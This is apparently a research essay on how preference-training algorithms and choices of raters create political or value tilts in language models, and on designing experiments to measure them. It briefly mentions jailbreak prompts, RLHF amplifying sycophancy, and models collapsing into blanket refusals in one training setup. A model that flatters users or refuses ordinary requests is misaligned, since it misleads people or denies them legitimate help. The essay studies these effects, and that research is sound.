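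In this example the three answers have equal Borda counts and so receive equal scores. KL-penalised training then leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged at any β, which a researcher might mistake for the effect of too strong a penalty. The earlier example with A, B and C has no cycle, so a single score per answer could have matched every majority by ranking them A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry fit did not produce that order.

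Absolute rules raise another difficulty, because some people hold that no amount of helpfulness can justify breaking them. For a finite list of answers, a single score can represent such a rule by placing every answer that breaks it below all the others. But once raters disagree, a rater who thinks an answer forbidden counts no more than one who mildly dislikes it. If 30% of raters think an answer forbidden and 70% slightly prefer it, the answer gets the same score as if nobody felt strongly. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, the trained model gives that answer 99.98% of the time. Likewise, if 70% of raters mildly dislike an answer, the model almost never gives it.

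Siththaranjan and colleagues observed a related effect when they combined two sets of human labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both sets. The comparison shows how much a constraint can weaken when one score also has to reward something else, although the harmlessness labels were not absolute rules.

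A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that collecting more comparisons cannot make up for this missing information. In one of their examples, the strategy with the highest total value ranks second on all three questions. It loses under Borda count to a strategy that narrowly wins two questions but ranks last on the third, where it is much worse. They prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the result falls far short of the best achievable, even with unlimited, error-free data. A small number of numerical ratings can remove most of this loss.

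The choice of algorithm still matters within these limits. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. Nash learning, which optimises against pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a score, has the best possible guarantee. Without a KL penalty, the ratio for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as large, and with one it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. These worst-case results measure how much satisfaction is lost, not which political side, if any, gains from the loss.

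### Whether the algorithm can favour a value for its content

Swapping the names A and B in the reference model, the labels and the candidate pool also swaps the trained model's probabilities for A and B. In the idealised theory, the algorithm therefore cannot by itself create a tilt towards one position's content, but it can reward a statistical pattern that one position fits better than another.

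The spread of scores is such a pattern. Suppose the reference model supports the death penalty half the time, with two equally common supportive answers that score +1 and -1, while every opposing answer scores 0. Both sides average 0. The optimum weights each answer by e raised to the power of its score divided by β, so the +1 answer gains more than the -1 answer loses. Support rises to 61% at β = 1 and to 79% at β = 0.5. If mirrored labels reverse the scores, support rises by the same amount, because the supportive answers still score +1 and -1. The calculation with two mirrored runs would therefore assign this rise to the part that does not follow the labels, where it could easily be mistaken for a content tilt. Comparing the spread of scores on each side before training would reveal the pattern.

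A value can also become more common because the answers that express it have other features that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if a trait is more common among the reference model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall, stronger optimisation makes it more common in the output. The trait can be a political position that the SFT model defends more fluently than the opposing one. Researchers can check for this in advance by scoring a sample of the SFT model's answers and comparing the scores of the two sides.

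A third pattern, identified by Halpern and colleagues, is that Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. That could give an advantage to moderate positions or to answers that present both sides, but the effect depends on which other answers are in the pool, so it is not a general preference for balance. If half the raters rank a supporting answer first, a balanced answer second and an opposing answer last, and the other half rank them in reverse, all three have a Borda count of 0.5. Adding a second, clumsier balanced answer that everyone ranks just below the first raises the first to 0.67 and leaves the supporting and opposing answers at 0.5.

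### Predictions that an experiment can check

The theory leads to these predictions, with tilts in log-odds:

- If two models differ only in their starting lean and train on the same labels, the difference between them survives in full under a KL penalty or DPO, at any β. Under SimPO it disappears, as it does under the matching regulariser for answers above the threshold.
- Halving β doubles the part of the tilt that follows the labels. With a 60–40 split, that part is 2.0 at β = 0.2 and 4.1 at β = 0.1.
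- After training on mirrored labels, half the sum of the two results equals the starting log-odds, provided that the scores are equally spread on both sides.
- When raters split evenly, KL-penalised training leaves the starting lean where it was, however weak the penalty.
- In the example with A, B and C, adding enough copies of C moves the model from A to B, and replacing the individual votes with majority labels moves it back.

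All of these predictions assume that training reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues state this as two hypotheses, that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that optimisation finds the best one. Real networks share their parameters across prompts, so training on immigration may also shift answers about the death penalty. Optimisation also normally stops early. If training in the worked case at β = 0.1 stopped halfway in log-odds, the model would give A about 35% of the time. This is close to the raters' 40%, so the model would look well calibrated, but only because training was unfinished.

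PPO and GRPO can also miss rare answers. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in 10,000 samples and 80% of raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give that answer 99% of the time, but PPO and GRPO may never sample it during training. The result would look like strong prior retention. DPO doesn't need to sample the answer, which is already in its dataset, but it constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Training can therefore lower both probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues list as a commonly observed failure, and the lost probability goes to answers that no rater compared.

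Longer training runs help separate these cases. A lean that is present at the optimum should persist as training continues, while one left over from unfinished training should keep shrinking. If an answer never appears in the samples, extra steps may not help, and the experimenter has to add examples of it to the SFT data before restarting.

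## Making preference data whose values are known

To test these predictions, an experimenter has to know which value each response expresses and how the labels divide between the values. Public preference datasets rarely include this information, and it is hard to recover afterwards.

*Value Imprint*, a 2024 audit, tried to identify the values in three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. The researchers drew up a list of human values from philosophy and ethics, used it to annotate 6,501 preferences, and trained a classifier on the annotations. In all three datasets, values such as knowledge and information seeking were the most common, while well-being, justice, and human and animal rights were the least common. But how often a value appears is not enough to determine whether the labels favour it. If justice appears as often in rejected responses as in chosen ones, the labels don't push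 a model towards or away from it.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what a reward model learned from HH-RLHF. They distinguished target features, which developers intend to teach, from spoiler features, which a model learns by accident. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each dialogue had. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score, with the other features held constant. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40.

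The trained reward model nevertheless gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs. Human raters often disagree at about that rate, and GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where the reward model contradicted the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues could not tell whether the disagreements came from noisy labels or an inaccurate reward model. If the labels followed a written rule, an experimenter would know which label was correct.

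### When the candidates are too alike

Many pairs show little difference in values partly because language models write the candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues measured the consequences in the study behind Community Alignment, a public preference dataset.

The researchers began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and chose the best of four short answers to each. One was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For most requests, the opposing values came from one of two dimensions in research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from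 survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and in English nearly all of the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This figure may overstate the mismatch because it excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The variation among people remained when the researchers included those choices.

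For the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, and compared three sets of candidate answers. For the first set, Llama 3.3 70B answered each prompt four times independently. The second set was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. For the third, Llama wrote four answers together under an instruction to represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

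An automated judge, GPT-4o, chose the candidate that best expressed a target value. The researchers then applied four methods: SFT, DPO, GRPO and prompt steering, which shows a model ten preferred answers without changing its weights. DPO and GRPO followed a round of SFT. The same judge compared each adapted model with the original, so a win rate of 50% means no overall change. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two dimensions:

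| Target value | Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models | One model, answers made to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional | SFT | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Traditional | SFT, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | SFT, then GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Secular-rational | Prompt steering | 50.3% | 50.2% | 53.8% |
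| Secular-rational | SFT | 51.3% | 49.9% | 57.0% |
| Secular-rational | SFT, then DPO | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Secular-rational | SFT, then GRPO | 51.9% | 49.9% | 64.4% |

All four methods did poorly when the candidates were similar and better when they differed. On the other dimension, making the candidates differ raised DPO's win rate from 50.9% to 80.8% for survival values and from 67.6% to 95.8% for self-expression. Prompt steering towards survival values gave the weakest result, reaching only 42.8% with the varied candidates, compared with 49.4% with answers from 21 models.

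In the GRPO comparison, Zhang and colleagues often used a stronger KL penalty with the similar candidates, because at weaker settings some models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. A weaker penalty could therefore explain part of GRPO's improvement. But for traditional values on the 8B model, the penalty was the same with both sets of Llama answers (β = 0.1), and the win rate still rose from 51.2% to 82.7%.

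Flawed candidate answers can affect every algorithm because no algorithm can learn a contrast that is missing from its data. If all four candidates are secular, the "most traditional" one is secular too. SFT trains the model to imitate it, and prompt steering uses it as an example. DPO learns whatever else distinguishes it from the other three, such as its length. GRPO trains on answers the model writes itself, but the model rarely writes a traditional one.

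In an experiment with mirrored labels, the value tilt would then be almost the same with either version of the labels, whichever algorithm the experimenter used. Someone who saw four algorithms produce the same tilt might rule out the algorithms and blame the raters, but changing the raters would not have helped either. To find the source of the tilt, the experimenter has to change the candidates while keeping the raters and the algorithm fixed.

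Collecting more independent samples is an inefficient way to get traditional answers. On the survey's prompts, sets of four independent answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when a model wrote four diverse answers together. If traditional answers were equally likely on every prompt, about 4% of independent answers would be traditional, and reaching 60% would take about 23 samples per prompt. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help.

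### Building opposed pairs

Asking for diverse answers makes a value gap more likely but doesn't determine its size or direction. Writing two opposed responses to each prompt is better for an experiment with mirrored labels.

The first step is to choose a topic with two sides that a model can defend equally well, such as the death penalty. Racism, one of the eleven topics that Bhatia and colleagues used, is unsuitable because safety training makes many models reluctant to write one of the sides. A researcher can recognize such a topic by the refusals or half-hearted answers on that side.

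The experimenter also has to define the two sides the same way when generating responses and when measuring the trained model. For family values, Bhatia and colleagues prompted the generator to support either inclusive or traditional families, but their judge assessed whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", so a defence of traditional families could count as support. This may be why DPO on the opposing labels raised one model's probability of a supportive answer on this topic by 0.18, almost as much as it raised the probability of an opposing answer (0.20).

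Next, one model should write both responses to the same prompt. Bhatia and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct because it seldom refused, and told it that it strongly supported or opposed a value and had to make this clear in every answer. If one response is instead edited into its opposite, a reward model may learn to recognise the editing. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, gives this as the reason synthetic pairs made by inserting errors often fail to generalise.

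Prompts can also favour one side. The dataset's supportive response to "What can we do to fight climate change?" lists strategies, while the opposing one discusses the economic costs of climate policy. Labels that favour opposition would therefore also reward failing to answer the question. Both sides can answer "Should the government spend more on fighting climate change?"

The two responses then need to match in length, tone, fluency and willingness to answer. The experimenter can count words, estimate tone with a classifier, and measure fluency by the average log-probability per token under the SFT model. The experimenter also needs to count refusals separately, because a judge may record them as neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions.

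Small differences in tone can affect a reward model. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of HH-RLHF in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Where the rejected response had become more positive, the odds that a previously correct ranking turned wrong rose by 12%.

To test the matching, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to predict which side a response takes, using only its length, tone, fluency and refusal status. An accuracy close to 50% on new pairs means that these features barely predict the side. At 70%, a preference for one side would also be a preference for a style. Comparing averages is less sensitive, since one side might contain both the shortest and the longest responses and still have the same average length. Matching can also remove part of the value itself. If people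 oppose the death penalty out of compassion, for example, removing every compassionate phrase would remove some of what they value.

To measure the value gap between two responses, Bhatia and colleagues had a judge estimate the probabilities that each was supportive, neutral or opposed, and took the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities. If one response has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the other has 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. However, a wholly supportive response and a wholly neutral one are also 1.41 apart, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the responses are opposed. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by subtracting each response's probability of opposition from its probability of support. The resulting scores differ by 2 when one response is wholly supportive and the other wholly opposed, and by 1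 when one is wholly supportive and the other wholly neutral.

People should also check a sample of the pairs, as Bhatia and colleagues did with 100. Finding no errors in 100 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. If the two responses in each pair differ too little in the values they express, the model will barely change under either set of labels, which is easy to mistake for prior retention.

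### Three sources of labels

The simplest source is a fixed rule, such as always choosing the response that supports the death penalty. These labels have a clear preference, so they suit a test for content tilt. They cannot test amplification, where training exaggerates a majority preference, because they are already unanimous. To create a 60–40 split, an experimenter can include ten copies of each pair and label six one way and four the other. Labelling each pair only once, with 60% of the labels supportive, would give the same overall split, but a large model could memorise each prompt's label.

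A simulated rater is a program that chooses between responses using a written utility function. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simple version in which each item is a list of 20 random numbers and its utility is a weighted sum of them. A biased rater uses slightly different weights, and a parameter μ controls the size of the difference. With weights of typical size, and ignoring random error, the two raters would disagree on about 7% of pairs at μ = 1 and 25% at μ = 4.5. For text, the numbers could be ratings of how compassionate, honest or fair a response is, but the labels would then depend on the accuracy of those ratings.

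Real raters are inconsistent, so a simulated one usually needs some random error. *ABC-Align* adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and says this makes roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous. But utilities in this set-up typically differ by several points, so the noise would reverse only 2 to 3% of labels. Reporting the share of labels that the noise reverses is safer.

If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of the utilities needs a similar check, because doubling every utility has the same effect as halving β. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which deals with sequences of actions rather than text, fixes the scale by requiring an average preference probability of 0.9.

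A written utility function is useful mainly because it records how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If including this information gives 20% of users 10 points of utility and takes one point from each of the others, it raises average utility by 1.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. An experimenter who knows the utilities can see that the comparisons had lost the strength of users' preferences before any algorithm used them.

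Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater valued an option at its number. At 0.8 and above, half the raters valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Option 0.9 therefore had a higher average utility than option 0.7 but a lower Borda count (0.5 against 0.8). The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

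Using survey answers from real groups, as Liu and colleagues did when they mixed Democrats' and Republicans' answers, means the experimenter does not have to invent the division of opinion. These answers are safest as labels for responses to the questions the survey asked, because the same divisions may not appear on other questions. The two value dimensions in the Community Alignment survey come from questions about topics such as God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that these dimensions did not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts, although people within each country differed a good deal. Using national survey scores to label answers about travel or wedding toasts could therefore create disagreements that the real populations do not have.

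### Raters who weigh costs and raters with absolute rules

Simulated raters can also differ in how they reason. Under a given training method, a model might learn to weigh one consideration against another more easily than it learns to treat something as forbidden. The method would then be biased towards a form of value, regardless of the value's political side.

A user might ask for a message to a friend whose first novel is poor. One response is truthful and tactful, and the other falsely praises the novel. A rater who weighs honesty against comfort scores each response for the comfort it gives and subtracts 4 points for a lie. If the truthful message gets 3 points for comfort and the false one gets 6, this rater chooses the truthful one, by 3 points to 2. If the false message gets 9 points for comfort, the rater chooses it, by 5 points to 3. A rater who never accepts a lie chooses the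 truthful message in both cases.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) shows how to write down the absolute rule. Each option has several scores in order of importance, and a less important score counts only if the options tie on all the more important ones. Here honesty comes first and comfort second, so no amount of comfort can make up for a lie.

The two raters disagree only when the lie's advantage in comfort is greater than 4 points, so the training data have to include such cases. The experimenter might train on advantages of up to 8 points and test on 12. A reward model trained on the absolute rater's labels might deduct 9 points for a lie, which would fit every label, and then score the lie above the truth at 12. Since a single score can represent the absolute rule, this would be a failure to generalise. For the rater who weighs honesty against comfort,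 preferring the lie at 12 would be correct. If a method treats every rule as a large but finite penalty, its errors will therefore appear with the absolute rater and grow with the benefits of lying.

The comparison is fair only if both raters judge the same pairs in the same format. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment (2021)* used ethics data in which questions about duties had yes-or-no labels, while utilitarian questions required choosing the more pleasant of two scenarios. It also counted a group of duty questions as correct only if the model got every one right. A difference in accuracy between the two types of question could therefore come from the format or the scoring.

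Both raters should also make errors equally often, although errors can make an absolute rule look as if it has exceptions. If noise reverses 10% of the absolute rater's labels, the rater will appear to have accepted some lies. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the best possible training result would then lie 10% of the time. Running the experiment with and without noise separates lying caused by label errors from lying caused by a weakness in the method.

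The experimenter should train on each rater's labels separately before pooling them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's seemingly avoidable error on pooled labels has two parts. One arises when the model fails to distinguish between responses, and the other when the raters' combined preferences have no consistent order. Representing responses in more detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the model then distinguishes more comparisons that no single score can fit. The result extends to DPO. Poor performance on pooled labels is therefore weak evidence that a method cannot learn either rater's values.

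Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect such mixing. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and they calculate how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains. For one version of the model trained on HH-RLHF, the response explained 89% of the variation with only the helpfulness labels and 77% with only the harmlessness labels, but 53% with both.

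### Mirrored labels and held-out topics

The experimenter should create the mirrored labels only after all filtering, since filtering each version separately could remove different pairs. To test the labels, the experimenter can train a reward model on the two versions combined. It should learn no preference, because every response is chosen as often as it is rejected. Reward models trained on each version separately should prefer opposite sides on new pairs. This second test is a manipulation check, which tests whether a change affected the stage it was meant to affect.

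Both arms also have to start from the same SFT model. The Community Alignment study did not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so reversing the target value changed the starting model as well as the labels. Choosing one answer from four adds another difference, because swapping the labels would turn one chosen and three rejected responses into three chosen and one rejected.

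The last step is to reserve some topics for testing. Bhatia and colleagues trained and tested on different prompts about the same eleven topics, so their results do not show whether a value learned on one topic spreads to another. Reserving whole topics can test for this, as long as the training prompts don't mention them, even in passing.

Held-out topics can also show whether a model has learned to agree with any proposal, which may happen if the chosen response always supports whatever the question mentions. Such a model would support both immigration and the death penalty, which usually draw support from opposite sides in American politics. Reversing the wording of half the questions, as in "Should the state abolish the death penalty?", means that agreeing no longer always expresses the same value. If the model's position on new topics changes with the wording of the question, it has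 learned to agree.

### Are synthetic preferences too clean?

Data made this carefully is unlike what a developer would collect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that raters change their minds as they work and that the way a screen displays the choices affects what they pick. Real responses often convey values through emphasis and omission, whereas one of the synthetic answers in the dataset by Bhatia and colleagues contains the phrase "Pro-choice advocates, like myself". Their results show most clearly for DPO that the kind of data matters. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 with synthetic pairs that favoured support, but by only 0.02 with UltraFeedback. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with the synthetic pairs than with UltraFeedback. A large effect on synthetic data therefore shows what an algorithm can do, but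 the same algorithm may have had a much smaller effect on a chatbot on the market.

The objection is weaker against experiments that test a mechanism. To find out whether DPO amplifies a 60% majority, a researcher needs to know that the majority is 60%, which is seldom possible with real data. Researchers can also add the imperfections of real data one at a time and predict the effect of each. Reversing 20% of the labels at random turns a 90% majority into 74% and cuts its log-odds from 2.20 to 1.05, so the part of the tilt that follows the labels should fall by about half. Adding pairs with no value gap should slow training without changing the split in the pairs that have one.

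Other kinds of untidiness are less predictable. If raters grow stricter during a session and see the topics in a fixed order, the later topics will seem to have stricter raters. Simulating raters who do this would show how large the effect could be. If a tilt appears only after the experimenter makes one side's answers longer, the likely cause is the algorithm's response to length, and the next test is whether that side's answers are also longer in real data.

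The final test should use human choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. For the opening prompts, a model wrote three of the four candidate responses so that their values would differ. Ten ratings give only a rough estimate of opinion on one prompt. If six out of ten people prefer an answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Researchers would therefore have to combine many prompts before comparing the predicted tilt with the one that training produces.

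## Swapping the people who rate

Mirrored labels reverse every preference in a dataset, but no real change of raters would do that. If a developer replaced liberal raters with conservative ones, only some labels would flip. To find out how much of a value tilt comes from the raters, an experimenter has to replace them and keep everything else the same.

In the ideal experiment, two rater pools judge the same pairs of responses under the same guidelines. The experimenter then trains two copies of one SFT model, one on each pool's labels, with the same algorithm, settings and order of examples. Suppose one pool supports the death penalty and the other opposes it. If the two models end up with different biases on the issue, the difference comes from either the raters or chance.

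If the models end up with the same tilt, the raters' views may still matter, because the responses may have been too similar for the two pools to rate differently. The experimenter should therefore compare the two sets of labels before training. Some swaps may change very little. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a series of scenarios, with ten raters for each. How often they chose an action that showed a given trait hardly varied with nationality, age or gender. But equal averages do not prove that the labels agree, because two groups could each choose the more assertive action half the time but in opposite scenarios. The labels therefore have to be compared pair by pair.

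### Two random halves of one pool

Two pools from the same population will also give somewhat different labels, and training can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose half of a population supports the death penalty, an experimenter recruits two pools of 100 people at random, and everyone chooses the response they agree with. The gap in support between the pools has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so one could easily contain 53.5% supporters and the other 46.5%. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, KL-penalised training that reached its optimum would produce one model that supports the death penalty about 80% of the time and another that supports it about 20% of the time. A researcher who had labelled the pools "men" and "women" would have mistaken this sampling difference for a large effect of gender.

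Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help much, and recruiting more people would help more. Someone who supports the death penalty will keep choosing the supportive response, so 20 ratings from that person still represent one opinion.

To measure how much models differ by chance, the experimenter can train them on random halves of a single pool of raters. With liberal and conservative raters, the experimenter splits each group in two and trains four models, one on each half. The two comparisons within a group show how far models differ by chance, and the four comparisons between a liberal half and a conservative half show the effect of the group plus chance. All six comparisons use pools of the same size, which matters because smaller pools differ more. The experimenter has to split the raters rather than their ratings, because otherwise the same people would appear in both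 halves and chance differences would look too small.

A single split may be unusually even or uneven, so it is better to split the raters more than once. Retraining on one half with a new random seed also shows how much of the variation comes from the training run and how much from the raters.

### Choosing the pools and combining their ratings

Ideally, both pools judge every item, which is called a crossed design. Giving each pool its own items covers more topics for the same money, but the models then also differ in the prompts and responses they learn from. In a crossed design, each item needs the same number of ratings from each pool, though no one person has to rate every item. If one pool gives more ratings, it supplies more training data and a steadier majority on each item.

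Reweighting an existing pool of raters is cheaper than recruiting a new one. If 10 of 100 raters are devout, counting each of them nine times gives the devout half of the total weight. But those ten people then represent half the population, and by the usual formula for weighted samples, the 100 raters provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't add a view that nobody in the pool holds.

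Recruiting a new pool avoids this problem but may change the working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different conditions. If one pool works in short paid sessions in March and the other in long ones in June, fatigue could look like a difference in values. The experimenter should run both pools at the same time and randomise the order of the items.

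Simulated raters can judge every item without fatigue, but a language model playing a conservative may not choose the responses that conservatives would. Survey answers express people's real opinions, but the respondents never saw the chatbot's responses, and a person can agree with a position and still dislike how a chatbot argues for it.

Combining the ratings within each group can exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer the supportive one. If the experimenter keeps every vote, the two datasets differ only slightly. If the experimenter keeps only each group's majority choice, every label in one dataset is the reverse of the label in the other, as though the groups disagreed completely. A large gap between the resulting models would then be due more to the voting rule than to differences between the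 raters.

Filtering out unreliable raters can also change the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it did not average out. If one pool contains more such raters than the other, part of the difference between the models will come from raters who answered carelessly or had no opinion. The experimenter can check for this by training with and without the filter. Removing the same number of raters at random provides a further comparison, since any smaller panel will reverse some close majorities.

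Identifying unreliable raters takes many ratings from each person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that the lowest reliability estimates in the preference dataset MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A filter based on such estimates would remove people for having done little work. Collecting many ratings per person conflicts with the need for many different people, so a reasonable compromise is to recruit widely and show each person a few items twice.

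Two groups of raters may understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent, so showing them items twice will not reveal the difference. If the two pools tend to read the word differently, swapping them changes the criterion as well as the judges. Asking raters to explain some of their choices would help to detect this.

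### Models trained on different social groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on ratings from different groups of people. The researchers recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

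The prompts were about gender, and the responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering. To vary the values in the responses, the researchers told the model to answer in different ways, such as as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. This gave the raters something to disagree about, and their ratings differed on 85% of the responses.

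Some of the disagreement was related to participants' gender, politics and race. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each of the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

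Further experiments kept the raters together and changed the rating scale, the way of combining ratings or the algorithm. Their effects on toxicity were larger:

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or binary scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together | 0.139 |

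Each comparison in the table changed more than one thing, so the table is only weak evidence that the choice of algorithm matters about four times as much as the choice between male and female raters.

### How much the groups' data had in common

Each participant rated five responses that the survey drew at random from a pool of about 1,760, although Ali and colleagues write that all participants saw the same set. Two groups could therefore have judged largely different responses. The 208 participants on the conservative side gave 1,040 ratings of each quality, which random draws would spread over about 45% of the responses. If a liberal sample of equal size also covered 45%, more than half of the responses in the conservative model's data would be missing from the liberal model's. The 138 Black participants would overlap even less with a White sample of equal size, sharing about a third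 of their responses. The comparison between men and women is the soundest in this respect, because each group would have covered about three-quarters of the responses.

Because the draws were random, the difference in items should not systematically favour either group, but it adds chance variation. Agreement within the groups was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two random halves of the same group could therefore have produced noticeably different labels, but Ali and colleagues do not report comparing such halves.

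They report that the group effects were consistent across the seven models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. A chance difference between the samples still could. For each comparison, all seven models learned from the same two samples of people and responses, so such a difference would push them all in the same direction.

Country could also affect the results. German participants read machine translations of the responses, which a native speaker had checked. If the White sample included more Germans than the Black sample, the comparison by ethnicity was partly a comparison of countries and languages.

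It is also unclear how the groups' ratings produced the differences between the models. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Conservatives' more generous rating cannot explain this alone, because adding a point to every conservative rating would not change how the responses rank. The two groups must have ranked the responses differently or rated different ones.

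Participants rated single responses, so the researchers had to build the preference pairs afterwards by treating the higher-rated response as chosen. Someone who rated one response had about a 1 in 440 chance of having rated any other given response. The two ratings in a pair would therefore usually come from different people, and pairing a lenient rater with a strict one could create a preference that neither held.

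The 0.139 difference between DPO and GRPO combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the data's format and coverage. DPO received pairs of responses, while GRPO received ratings converted into rewards, from 1 for the least toxic to 0 for the most. Participants also never rated the new answers that GRPO trains on. A fairer test would fit one reward model to the ratings, use it to score new answers for GRPO, and use the same scores to label pairs for DPO.

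The results on combining ratings are easier to interpret. Compared with no training, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response lowered it by 0.229, and majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Averaging and majority vote both leave one label per response, so the number of labels cannot explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that each response had only about three raters, who often chose three different points on the scale. The researchers broke these ties at random, so majority vote often amounted to picking one rater at random. Doing this for every response gave almost the same result, a reduction of 0.146. Keeping only unanimous ratings lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but it also discarded about 85% of the responses.

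Much of the improvement did not depend on which quality people had rated. DPO on the toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as DPO on the emotional-awareness ratings (0.083). Both kinds of training may have taught the models to avoid the worst of the uncensored responses, whichever group supplied the ratings. The study suggests that changing the raters shifts a model's behaviour slightly, but it can't establish that the algorithm matters more than the raters do.

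### Whether a model picks its own group's answers

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) has better-matched data but no human raters. The researchers took Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys and divided the respondents into 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. A language model rewrote each survey question as a message to a chatbot and wrote replies defending each possible answer. For each group, the reply defending the most common answer became the chosen response, and a reply defending another answer became the rejected one.

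Within each division, such as Democrats versus Republicans, every group had the same questions and number of pairs. The researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on each group's pairs, once with SFT and once with DPO. In a third condition, they changed no weights and only added a one-line description of the user's group to the prompt.

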